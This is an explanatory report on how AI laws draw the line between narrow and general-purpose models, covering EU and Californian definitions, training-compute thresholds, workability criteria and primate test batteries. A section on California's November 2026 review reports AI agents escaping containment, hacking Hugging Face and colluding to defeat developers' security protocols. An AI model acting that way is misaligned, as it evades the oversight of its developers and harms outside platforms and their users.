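# Drawing a measurable line between narrow and general AI for regulation

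## What the law means by a general-purpose model

Artificial intelligence (AI) models differ in how many kinds of work they can do. A weather model predicts the future state of the atmosphere from its present state, while a chatbot can draft contracts, debug software and translate Hungarian. Most AI rules attach duties to a use, such as sorting job applications, so it hardly matters what else the model can do. Since 2024, some legislatures have also attached duties to certain models because they are general.

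The chatbot's provider has the duties that come with a general-purpose model, and the forecaster's provider does not. Nobody is likely to dispute either classification. Other models are harder to classify for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Examples include a model that only transcribes speech but does so in ninety languages, and a model trained on protein sequences that has a dozen uses in biology. To classify such models, the Office needs to know their *generality*, meaning how widely a model's competence spreads over kinds of task. A *narrow* model is competent at one task or a small family of them. No AI law yet sets out a way to measure the difference between narrow and general models.

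### The European definition, part by part

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It defines a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), cited here from the European Commission's online text. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, splits this definition into four parts in *General-purpose AI models*, and this section follows their order.

The definition begins with an AI model, "including where" developers have trained it on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, a model learns by predicting hidden parts of its training data, without human labels. The word "including" makes such training an example rather than a requirement, so a model trained another way can still qualify. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act lists unsupervised and reinforcement learning as alternatives.

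*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), points out that the legislators defined "AI system" but not "AI model". Under Recital 97, a model becomes a system once someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For the chatbot, then, the class covers the underlying trained network but not the product built around it. This boundary is harder to apply in testing because, as Burden and colleagues observe, the components around a model affect how well it performs. Anyone testing for generality therefore has to decide how much of the system to include.

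The second part of the definition matters most. It requires a general-purpose model to show "significant generality" and to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Almost every word in those phrases needs a quantity, and the definition gives none. "Competently" could mean better than chance, good enough to sell, or as good as a trained person. "Distinct" is even harder to apply, because the number of tasks depends on how finely they are divided. If each kind of forecast counts separately, such as wind over Lisbon or frost in Oslo, a weather forecasting model performs thousands of tasks. With a coarse enough division, a chatbot performs only one, which is continuing a text. Any measure of generality therefore first needs a defensible list of task kinds.

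The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", and Recital 97 gives software libraries, programming interfaces, downloads and physical copies as examples. Others must also be able to build the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications", whether or not anyone has done so yet.

The last part excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Recital 97 adds a second exception for a provider that uses its own model only for internal work, if that work is not essential to a product or service for third parties and does not affect the rights of natural persons.

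Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. They guide interpretation where an article is ambiguous but do not bind on their own. Recital 97 bases the definition on "key functional characteristics", above all generality and competence. Under the Act's *Recital 98*, generality could "also" follow from a model's number of parameters (its adjustable values), and models with at least a billion parameters "should be considered" general if they were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale.

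Recitals 97 and 98 can classify the same model differently. A large forecasting model trained to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the last one arguably learns by self-supervision. With a billion parameters, it would meet the wording of Recital 98 but fail the functional test in Recital 97 on any ordinary view of what a task is. Recital 99 helps somewhat by giving large generative models as a typical example, since they produce text, audio, images or video flexibly enough to suit many tasks, but it does not settle borderline cases. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission uses a proxy for the definition, based on 10^23 arithmetic operations of training plus certain output types, with exceptions in both directions. The Commission acknowledges in its questions and answers on the guidelines that they are not binding, that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can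 interpret the Act authoritatively, and that each case will need its own assessment.

### What a provider inside the class owes

The duties mostly concern documentation and disclosure. According to the same European Commission page, a provider must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative within it. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the upper tier, have heavier duties such as adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025,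 but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring these rules. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, explains that the AI Office prefers to start with technical talks and use these powers only when talks are not enough. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers apply to any company offering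 a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer for such providers, infers from the requests that the Office expects each provider to have checked the general-purpose criteria already. So the first person to apply Article 3(63) to a model usually works for the company that built it and has an obvious interest in the answer.

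The forecaster's provider is not free of all regulation, because the Act also sorts AI systems into risk tiers by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists safety components of critical infrastructure, such as transport, as high-risk, and a forecasting system used as such a component could well qualify. An amending regulation of July 2026 pushed back the deadlines for high-risk systems, as the law firm Cooley reports in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, but left the general-purpose duties in force. For now, falling outside the general-purpose class therefore makes more difference than the drafters planned in 2024. Classification now also affects supervision, because the amendment gives the AI Office sole oversight of a system whose provider also built the general-purpose model beneath it, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation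 enters into force*.

### California's foundation model

California reached a similar class by a different route. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, governs "foundation models", and a model must meet three conditions together to be one:

- "Trained on a broad data set."
- "Designed for generality of output."
- "Adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks."

The second condition differs notably from Article 3(63), which requires a model to *display* generality. That is a matter of behaviour, and the natural evidence is a set of test results. The Californian text requires that someone *designed* the model for generality, so the natural evidence is what the developer intended, as shown in design documents, training plans and perhaps marketing. A model that engineers built for one job, but that turned out to do forty, would display generality without having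 been designed for it. A model meant to do everything that does nothing well would fail the European test for lack of competence. SB 53 has no competence requirement, and such a model could meet its third condition if others could adapt it to many tasks, even if it performs none of them well as shipped. The legislature also left "generality of output" undefined, so it might mean many kinds of task or merely many kinds of content.

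The European text mentions a large amount of training data only as an example, whereas California's first condition is that the model be trained on a "broad data set". The weather-forecasting model probably fails that condition, though its provider could argue that several decades of worldwide weather records are broad enough.

The law imposes few duties on developers of foundation models in general. The main duties fall on developers of *frontier* models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and face penalties of up to $1 million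 per violation. Because a frontier model must first be a foundation model, these duties don't apply to a forecasting model that was never "designed for generality of output", however much computing power was used to train it. Any dispute over whether a model meets that condition would depend on the meaning of the quoted phrase, which the law does not define.

### Definitions elsewhere

Few other jurisdictions have defined generality. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the laws, guidance and strategies of nineteen countries and the EU. They left out the United States and China because those two host the leading developers. They found 101 relevant instruments, of which only 42 define the class of models they concern.

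Those documents contain 52 definitions from seventeen jurisdictions. Eight define "general-purpose AI", while 27 define "generative AI", thirteen "large language model" and six "foundation model". Schwab and colleagues checked each definition for six features, including large scale, training on vast unlabelled data and the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Just over two thirds don't mention the variety of tasks, which is the feature that separates a general model from a narrow one. Eighteen contain none of the six features because they define generative AI only by its output. Definitions are least common in binding instruments, where they would matter most, and only five of the twenty binding instruments have one.

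Only the EU covers all six features. That finding should carry less weight because the researchers, as they acknowledge, drew the features partly from the AI Act. They also chose the sample deliberately rather than randomly. Neither point much affects the central count, which depends on whether each text mentions a range of tasks.

Korea and Singapore use very different criteria. Korea's Enforcement Decree sets three conditions that must all hold: a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, a state-of-the-art test and a severity test. None of Korea's four definitions refers to performing a variety of tasks. This suggests that Korean law picks out large, advanced models, which are usually general but don't have to be. Singapore's framework for generative AI, which is non-binding guidance, applies according to the type of output alone. It therefore covers a small tool that composes ringtones but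 excludes a very general model that generates no content, such as one that produces only classifications or decisions.

### Generality, capability and human-level AI

Article 3(63) sets a much lower bar for a "general-purpose" model than for artificial general intelligence (AGI), though the similar names make the two easy to confuse. AGI usually means a system that matches people across nearly everything the human mind can do. Article 3(63) requires competence over a wide range of tasks, with no mention of human performance and no suggestion that the range must be complete. A chatbot that an expert would beat at every task could still be a general-purpose model. A regulator can classify it without deciding whether anyone has built AGI.

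A second confusion is between generality and capability. Capability is how well a model performs a given kind of task, while generality is how many kinds it can handle. Chess programs have been able to beat any human player for years, but they can only play chess. In a hypothetical example, two models are tested in four areas, each scored from 0 to 100. One scores 100, 20, 20 and 20, and the other scores 40 in all four. The first is a specialist and the second a generalist, but both average 40, so a regulator who saw only the averages could not tell them apart.

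Legislators have used both the breadth and the height of a model's capabilities. The phrase "wide range of distinct tasks" describes breadth. The next point of Article 3 uses "high-impact capabilities" for height, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold changes as those models do. In policy debates, "frontier" models are likewise those at or near the state of the art. Schwab and colleagues treat them as a subset of general-purpose models and stress that a general-purpose model need not be at the frontier.

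### From a concept to a line

Officials cannot measure generality directly. An *operationalisation* is a stated procedure that turns a concept like this into something they can measure. For example, drink-driving law is meant to stop people driving when they are too impaired, but nobody can observe that directly at the roadside. The law instead uses the concentration of alcohol in the blood, estimated from a breath sample. The *threshold* is the value at which the legal position changes, which is 0.08 percent in most American states. A driver at 0.079 percent is hardly safer than one at 0.081 percent, but the law has to treat them differently.

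The concept, the measure and the limit can each be wrong separately. Some drivers are dangerous well below the alcohol limit, and tired drivers are dangerous with no alcohol in them, so blood alcohol is not the same as impairment. A legislature could also choose a good measure and set the limit at the wrong level. When people dispute an AI threshold, it helps to ask whether they doubt that generality is the right concept, doubt that a given procedure captures it, or think the number is too high.

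One way to measure generality is a *task battery*, a set of tests given to the same subjects to compare their abilities across different kinds of problem. A battery for AI models might include arithmetic, summarising, searching a long document and learning a new rule from a few examples. The chatbot would get a score on each test. The forecaster accepts no text, so it could not take most of them, and the tester would have to decide whether that counts as zero. A threshold, such as "competent on at least seven tests out of ten", would then convert the scores into a classification. The result would depend on choices about which tests to include, what score counts as competent and how many tests a model must pass.

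### What makes a line workable

A procedure that identified general models perfectly would still be useless to the official if it took two years and required the developer's cooperation throughout. Two official documents describe what a legal line needs besides accuracy.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review certain definitions every year, under section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that a definition will cover them, how complex that determination is, and whether outside parties can verify it. It took public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

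The other is the JRC study. Burden and colleagues, outside experts whose opinions are not the Commission's position, set themselves four design considerations. Their approach had to follow Article 3(63) and its recitals, make it easy to determine whether a model qualifies, be difficult to circumvent, and stay relevant for about two years. The first of these is really about accuracy. The other three join California's to make five workability criteria:

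| Criterion | What it requires | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early | A developer can tell before training or deployment whether the rule will apply | California Legislature |
| Simple | The test is clear, objective and quick to apply | California Legislature; Burden and colleagues |
| Verifiable | Someone other than the developer can check the answer | California Legislature |
| Hard to game | A developer cannot slip under the line by manipulating the measure | Burden and colleagues |
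| Lasting | The line still makes sense in about two years | Burden and colleagues |

These criteria conflict with each other and with accuracy. A developer can plan its computing budget before training starts, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so any measure of behaviour is at a disadvantage on earliness. Publishing the exact tests makes a rule simpler to apply and easier for outsiders to check, but it also lets developers train for the tests or fail them on purpose. The two-year horizon is short for a statute but probably realistic given how fast models change, so whoever sets a line should expect to reset it.

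California requires the Department to consider updating the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, which covers the compute and revenue figures. It does not require the same review for "foundation model", the definition containing the words about generality that a model must meet to be regulated at all.

A measure can score well on all five criteria and still classify models wrongly. Recital 98's parameter count does fairly well on most of them, since a developer knows the number before training begins and an outsider with access to the model can count the parameters, but it could still put the weather-forecasting model in the same class as the chatbot.

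## Training compute and output type as stand-ins for generality

A parameter count doesn't measure how much data a developer used to train a model. A network with a billion parameters, or adjustable values, can be useless if its developer trains it on very little data. Recital 98 also includes "a large amount of data" as a criterion, but gives no figure. The Commission therefore combined size and data in a single number, *training compute*, which is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

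Under its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or images or video from a text prompt. Neither condition measures how many kinds of task the model can do, and the Commission acknowledges that the criterion is "not an absolute rule". A model that meets both conditions may "exceptionally" fall outside the class if it lacks significant generality, and a model below the compute threshold may still belong if it has significant generality. The definition in Article 3(63) of the AI Act still decides whether a model is general-purpose. In practice, the criterion mostly determines which providers will have to argue about whether their models fit that definition.

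### How the line moved from 10^22 to 10^23

The EU AI Office explained the rule in *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, a working document from April 2025. It thought it impossible to list precisely the tasks that make a model general. It found benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, useful in some cases but "still too immature" to support reliable criteria. The Office also wanted a measure that companies could easily check themselves, because many would need to find out whether the rules applied to them. It called training compute "an imperfect proxy", but the best available for legal certainty.

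The draft put the line at 10^22 FLOP of training compute and applied it to any model that could generate text or images. The Office would presume that a model above the line was general-purpose and that a model below it was not, unless there was evidence to the contrary.

Less than three months later, the Commission published a threshold ten times higher. It justified both figures by reference to the billion-parameter model in Recital 98. The draft estimated that developers typically train such a model with about 10^22 FLOP, while the Commission now gives 10^23 FLOP as the typical amount for a billion parameters and a large dataset. Since the recital had not changed, the difference must come from judgments about how much compute is typical or how large a dataset counts as large. A tenfold disagreement is unsurprising in a field where training compute varies by factors of thousands, but it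 suggests that the number is only loosely tied to the legal text.

The Commission's explanation of the guidelines still gave 10^23 as the compute threshold in April 2026. The AI Office had warned in the draft that this part, and the threshold in particular, would probably change as the technology developed.

### What 10^23 operations amounts to

For the kind of network behind most chatbots, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

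compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six comes from adding the operations in the two steps of training. For each token, the network first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

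Training a model with one billion parameters takes 6 × 10^9 operations per token, so the model reaches the Commission's line of 10^23 operations after roughly 17 trillion tokens. It would have reached the draft line of 10^22 after roughly 1.7 trillion.

Seventeen trillion tokens is a lot of text for a billion-parameter model. A common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed compute budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, which here means 20 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/800 of the Commission's threshold. Developers often train small models for much longer because they are cheap to run afterwards, so 17 trillion is not absurd. Still, a billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would use only 6 × 10^22 FLOP. It would plausibly satisfy Recital 98, which has no compute figure, but not the Commission's criterion.

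Very different models can also use the same amount of training compute. A developer following the twenty-token rule would spend 10^23 FLOP on a model with about 29 billion parameters, trained on about 580 billion tokens. The formula gives the same compute for this model as for the billion-parameter model above, although the two would probably have different capabilities.

The word "parameters" is also ambiguous. Many recent models contain several sub-networks and use only some of them for each token. The EU AI Office specifies in a footnote that the relevant number when calculating compute is the parameters active in each pass through the network. A model with ten billion parameters that uses one billion per pass therefore counts as a one-billion-parameter model for compute, but as a ten-billion-parameter model under the plain wording of Recital 98.

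Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that an AI chip sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. Reaching the lower European threshold of 10^23 FLOP would then take about 69,000 chip-hours, or a month on a hundred chips, and cost roughly $140,000. Salaries, data and failed experiments would add to that, but a start-up could still afford it, as could some university groups.

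### Which models fall on which side

The AI Office's draft included worked examples, and the final guidelines also cover transcription, image upscaling, weather and games. The table applies both versions of the output condition to a set of models, assuming 10^24 FLOP of training compute for each, which is well above both thresholds.

| Model | Draft condition: text or images | Final condition: language, or images or video from text | General-purpose? |
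|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad web text | Met | Met | Yes |
| Speech model with a range of tasks similar to a text model's | Not met | Met | Yes |
| Model that only transcribes speech | Met | Met | No |
| Model trained only on code | Met | Met | Probably not, according to the draft |
| Model that only sharpens low-resolution images | Met | Not met | No |
| Weather model | Not met | Not met | No |
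| Game-playing model | Not met | Not met | No |

The new wording improved the classification in two rows. The draft would have missed the speech model, and the AI Office had to bring it back in by pointing to benchmark results. The final version includes language in audio form, so the model qualifies directly. The image sharpener met the draft condition because it produces images, and someone then had to argue for excluding it. It does not meet the final condition because its input is an image rather than text.

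The weather model falls outside the definition because of its output type, regardless of how much compute its developer used. This criterion resolves the conflict between Recitals 97 and 98 over large forecasting models without requiring anyone to count the tasks they perform.

Transcription models are a harder case. They produce text and may use enough compute to meet both conditions, in which case only an exception keeps them from counting as general. The EU AI Office reasons in the draft that such a model can competently perform only "a narrow set of tasks". This is surely right for a plain transcriber, and probably for one that handles ninety languages, but the Office does not explain how many more functions would make the model general. A developer could add translation, then meeting summaries, then answers to questions about what somebody said. At some point the model would become general,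 but neither compute nor output type would show when, because both can stay the same throughout.

In spring 2025 the AI Office described coding as a narrow set of tasks, so the provider of a model trained only on code could rebut the presumption. This example is less convincing now that AI agents do much of their work by writing and running programs, which can do accounts, simulate a bridge or search a library. Whether coding is one task or thousands depends on how finely tasks are divided, and the same question makes the legal definition hard to apply. The draft gives coding as an example of a narrow set of tasks but no principle for deciding other cases.

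Protein models raise a different problem because a protein sequence is a string of letters, and biologists call some of these networks "protein language models". Under the draft, such strings might have counted as "text". The final version uses the word "language", which most readers would take to mean human language. On that reading, a protein model with a dozen scientific uses does not meet the criterion, and the AI Office would have to show significant generality in some other way before treating the model as general-purpose.

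The output condition also seems to suit language better than pictures. A translation, a legal argument and a recipe are all text, so a model that produces text well may be doing many kinds of work. An image generator can draw a horse or a circuit board, but by most ways of counting these are the same kind of task with different content. The Commission's justification for the output types follows Recital 99. An image generator meets the output condition even if it cannot answer a simple question. A robot controller that can cook, weld and fold laundry does not meet it, because it produces movements.

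### The higher lines pick out frontier models

Several laws also use higher training compute thresholds to identify the most advanced models. These thresholds are easy to confuse with 10^23 because the unit is the same. The last two columns below again assume 17 trillion training tokens and the illustrative chip prices.

| Line | Where it applies | What crossing it indicates | Parameters needed | Rough chip cost |
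|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guidelines | The model is general-purpose, if its output type also fits | 1 billion | $140,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | The model has high-impact capabilities | 100 billion | $14 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York | The model is a frontier model | 1 trillion | $140 million |

In the EU, a model that is already general-purpose is presumed to pose systemic risk once it reaches the 10^25 line. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the line, or of learning that the model will reach it. According to the European Commission, the provider can argue in the same notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for other reasons. If the Commission rejects the argument, the heavier duties apply from the moment the model reached the line. If it accepts the argument, those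 duties end when the provider is told of the decision. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

California's threshold of 10^26 operations is more mechanical. It counts compute from the main training run and from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Most duties also depend on the developer's revenue. In October 2025, outside analysts estimated that only a few models exceeded the threshold. Illinois has since passed a frontier law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups it with California's and New York's laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

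Raising the compute threshold does not help separate narrow from general models. Moving it from 10^25 to 10^26 operations would limit regulation to fewer models that cost more to train, whether they are narrow or general. California relies on the term "foundation model" to exclude a large but narrow forecasting model, and the EU relies on the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63).

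### Is the frontier line too high or too low?

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models the company released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Claude models were among the strongest available to the public in 2026. If California's method of counting gives the same result, most of that year's Claude releases were not "frontier models" under SB 53, so Anthropic did not have to publish the transparency reports that the law requires for new frontier models. Anthropic could publish the reports anyway, and it would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold.

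A law that uses a fixed threshold of 10^26 training operations to identify the most advanced models exempts more capable models as time passes. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training, for instance with better data, better network designs or a small model that learns from a larger one's answers. They can also let a finished model reason for longer before it replies, which uses compute for each question but adds nothing to the training total. A model just below 10^26 in 2026 is therefore likely to be a good deal more capable than one just below it in 2023.

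Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with a lower compute threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported in October that the draft was circulating on Capitol Hill and would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote on X that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill as drafted would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

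Sacks raised the subject again on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about a hundred times the proposed threshold. The extra costs of such a low threshold could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge. Anthropic is one of those laboratories, so the objection suggests that Amodei's call may be self-interested.

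Sacks's complaint is probably correct about "eventually". On the illustrative prices above, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million in chip time, which a well-funded start-up can already pay. The price of an operation tends to fall as chips improve, so the number of companies above any fixed line will grow. How much this matters depends on what the law requires of a company above the line, and on whether it also has a size test. California's revenue test spares a small company most of the duties even if it trains a very large model, so a low compute line need not burden start-ups.

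The hundredfold gap is less persuasive because it compares the proposed line with the largest training runs, whereas McCandlish was describing most of one leading company's products. Both figures can be right, since a laboratory may train one very large model and release several smaller ones. But a line set near 10^27 to match the largest runs would then leave out most of the Claude models that people used in 2026. Sacks wants the line to rise with the most expensive models, but anyone worried about what a given model can do has reason to want it lowered each year as training becomes more efficient.

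The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) says the frontier category is meant for the few very capable models whose risks might be exceptionally grave, and warns that a line drawn too broadly burdens relatively benign ones. Keeping the category small can conflict with covering every dangerous model. If models that are cheap to train become dangerous, a regulator will have to give up one of these aims, and better estimates of training compute would not resolve the conflict.

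### California's review of November 2026

In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state of California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the same incident was reportable under the EU AI Act, though future incidents may not be.

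The 10^26 line determines which models are frontier models, and the reporting rules determine which events involving those models are serious enough to report. A lower compute line would not have made the Hugging Face hack any more reportable, so the hack does not show that the line failed. McCandlish's figure is better evidence about the line because it concerns which models the line covers.

California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a review in September. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and published the review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that worked, sometimes independently and sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols.

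The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. It sets out these main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline standards for all AI companies.
- Independent testers should check models during training, development and deployment.
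- Companies should report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting their models down, and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state should be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Two of these affect where a compute line is useful. Duties that begin at release come too late for a model that escapes during testing. Training compute gives a regulator at least some warning at that stage, since a developer knows roughly how large a run will be before starting it. The baseline standards would make a compute line less important because, if they really covered all AI companies, a company's basic duties would no longer depend on whether its model exceeded 10^26. The legislature would still have to define "AI company" and decide whether the term covers, for example,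 a bank that trains a small fraud detector.

The recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra plans to work on them with the legislature from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The Department of Technology's separate annual review could also change who falls within SB 53. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the review is meant to keep the law responsive to technological advances. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that California's decisions may matter well beyond the state.

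### How well compute works as a legal measure

Compute has kept its place in these laws because the alternatives are worse in practical ways. Besides being known early, it costs almost nothing to calculate. The result is also a count of physical operations, which leaves less room for argument than a judgement about competence. Scored on the five workability criteria, compute and output type do rather differently:

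| Criterion | Training compute | Output type |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Good: the developer plans it in advance, though later fine-tuning can add to it | Good: the developer chooses it at the design stage |
| Simple | Good for a single training run, less so when a model has several sources | Good, apart from odd cases such as protein sequences |
| Verifiable | Fair: a regulator can demand the records, but the public usually has to estimate | Very good: anyone with access can see what the model produces |
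| Hard to game | Fair: a developer can move work outside the count | Fair: a developer can withhold an output type, at a commercial cost |
| Lasting | Poor | Fair: new types, such as robot movements, will need adding |

Officials can verify training compute more easily than outsiders can. The European Commission lists computational resources and energy consumption among the things providers must document for the AI Office. Outsiders can apply the formula only if a company has published its parameter and token counts, and leading companies often publish neither. For this reason, the October 2025 count of models above California's threshold was an estimate, and a remark by one Anthropic employee could change outsiders' understanding a year later.

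The obvious way to game a compute threshold is to train a large model, keep it in-house and use its answers to train a smaller one for sale. The smaller model gains some of the large one's ability with far less compute. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act covers part of this by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data toward the cumulative total. It is less clear how much of the large model's own training should count, particularly if several products are trained on its answers. A company might also build on someone else's model. The Commission treats that company as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

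Compute's greatest weakness as a measure is that it becomes less accurate over time. At the lower European threshold, both kinds of error will grow. As training becomes more efficient, developers will be able to make general models with less than 10^23 FLOP, and the criterion will miss them. As chips become cheaper, more developers of narrow models will exceed 10^23 FLOP, and the criterion will wrongly include those models that produce text. Raising the threshold would reduce the second problem but make the first worse. The Commission can deal with either through exceptions, but each exception requires someone to judge how many kinds of task a model performs competently, and the compute threshold was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

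The EU AI Office said in its draft that it would keep looking for other ways to assess generality that smaller companies could use with relative ease. The most direct alternative is to give models a varied set of tasks and see how many they can do.

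## How comparative psychologists build a test battery

Comparative psychologists study how minds differ between species, and some were already giving sets of tasks to rats in the 1930s. An animal cannot read instructions or explain a wrong answer. It may fail a task because it is frightened, not hungry, or unable to see the colours on the apparatus. Researchers have therefore put much effort into working out whether equal scores mean the same thing in different kinds of subject, which they need to know before ranking them.

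### The Primate Cognition Test Battery

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) introduced the Primate Cognition Test Battery in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* to find out why people can do so much that apes cannot. One possibility is that a human brain, roughly three times the size of an ape's, is better at everything, including memory, learning and planning. Another is that small children are unusual mainly in how well they communicate with other people and learn from them, and that they get the rest from their culture. If brain size explains the difference, children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If social skill explains it, children too young for school should beat apes on social tasks but not on physical ones.

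The subjects were 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia, and 105 German children aged two and a half. None had seen the tasks before. Each subject did all sixteen, which took three to five hours over several days. In most tasks an experimenter sat behind a table, facing the subject through a window or mesh, and hid a reward. The subject then chose a cup by putting a finger through a hole.

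The tasks fall into six scales. The first three in the table make up the physical domain, and the last three make up the social domain. "Theory of mind" means understanding what others want, see or know.

| Scale | What the subject has to do | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Remember where a reward is, or follow it as cups move | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Quantities | Pick the larger of two amounts, sometimes after the experimenter adds to one | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
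| Causality | Find a reward from the rattle or bulge it makes; use a stick; pick a tool that will work | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Social learning | Open a tube after watching someone else do it | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Communication | Use a person's pointing or gaze; point; get the attention of someone looking away | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Theory of mind | Follow a person's gaze; work out what a person tried and failed to do | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

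Each score is the average proportion of correct responses. In the physical domain, children and chimpanzees both averaged 0.68, and orangutans 0.59. In the social domain, children averaged 0.74, chimpanzees 0.36 and orangutans 0.33. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills. They also suggested that humans might instead be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's minds, because the children did better than the apes on the causality tasks that involved no active use of a tool.

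These averages depend heavily on two short tasks. Each subject had one trial at raking in a reward with a stick, and 74 percent of the chimpanzees succeeded, against 23 percent of the children. Judging by the published figures, tasks appear to count equally within a scale, and scales equally within a domain, so that single trial cancels out the children's lead on the other three causality tasks. Without it, children would score 0.80 on causality and chimpanzees 0.63, and the tie in the physical domain would become a lead for the children of 0.73 to 0.67. Social learning has only three trials but makes up a third of the social score. Leaving it out would cut the children's social lead over chimpanzees from 0.38 to 0.20. The children's advantage would still be much larger in the social domain than in the physical one, so the main finding holds, but its size depends heavily on how the battery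 weights its parts.

Guessing also affects the scores. A subject choosing at random between two cups will be right half the time, and one choosing among three will be right a third of the time. A common correction rescales the score so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1:

corrected score = (observed score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chimpanzees scored 0.61 on the two-cup rattle task and 0.64 on a three-cup hidden-reward tracking task. Corrected for guessing, which succeeds more often with two cups than with three, the scores are 0.22 and 0.46. Subjects could earn points by guessing on nine of the ten physical tasks but only two of the six social ones, so a chimpanzee's scores of 0.68 on physical tasks and 0.36 on social tasks don't show that it is about twice as good at physical problems.

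### Domains chosen in advance or found in the data

Herrmann and colleagues took the domains of their battery from a theory of what primates need. Finding food requires skill with space, quantities and causes, while living in a group requires communicating, learning from others and predicting what they will do. Starting from a theory gives a battery a clear rationale and commits the researchers to their choice of domains before they see any results.

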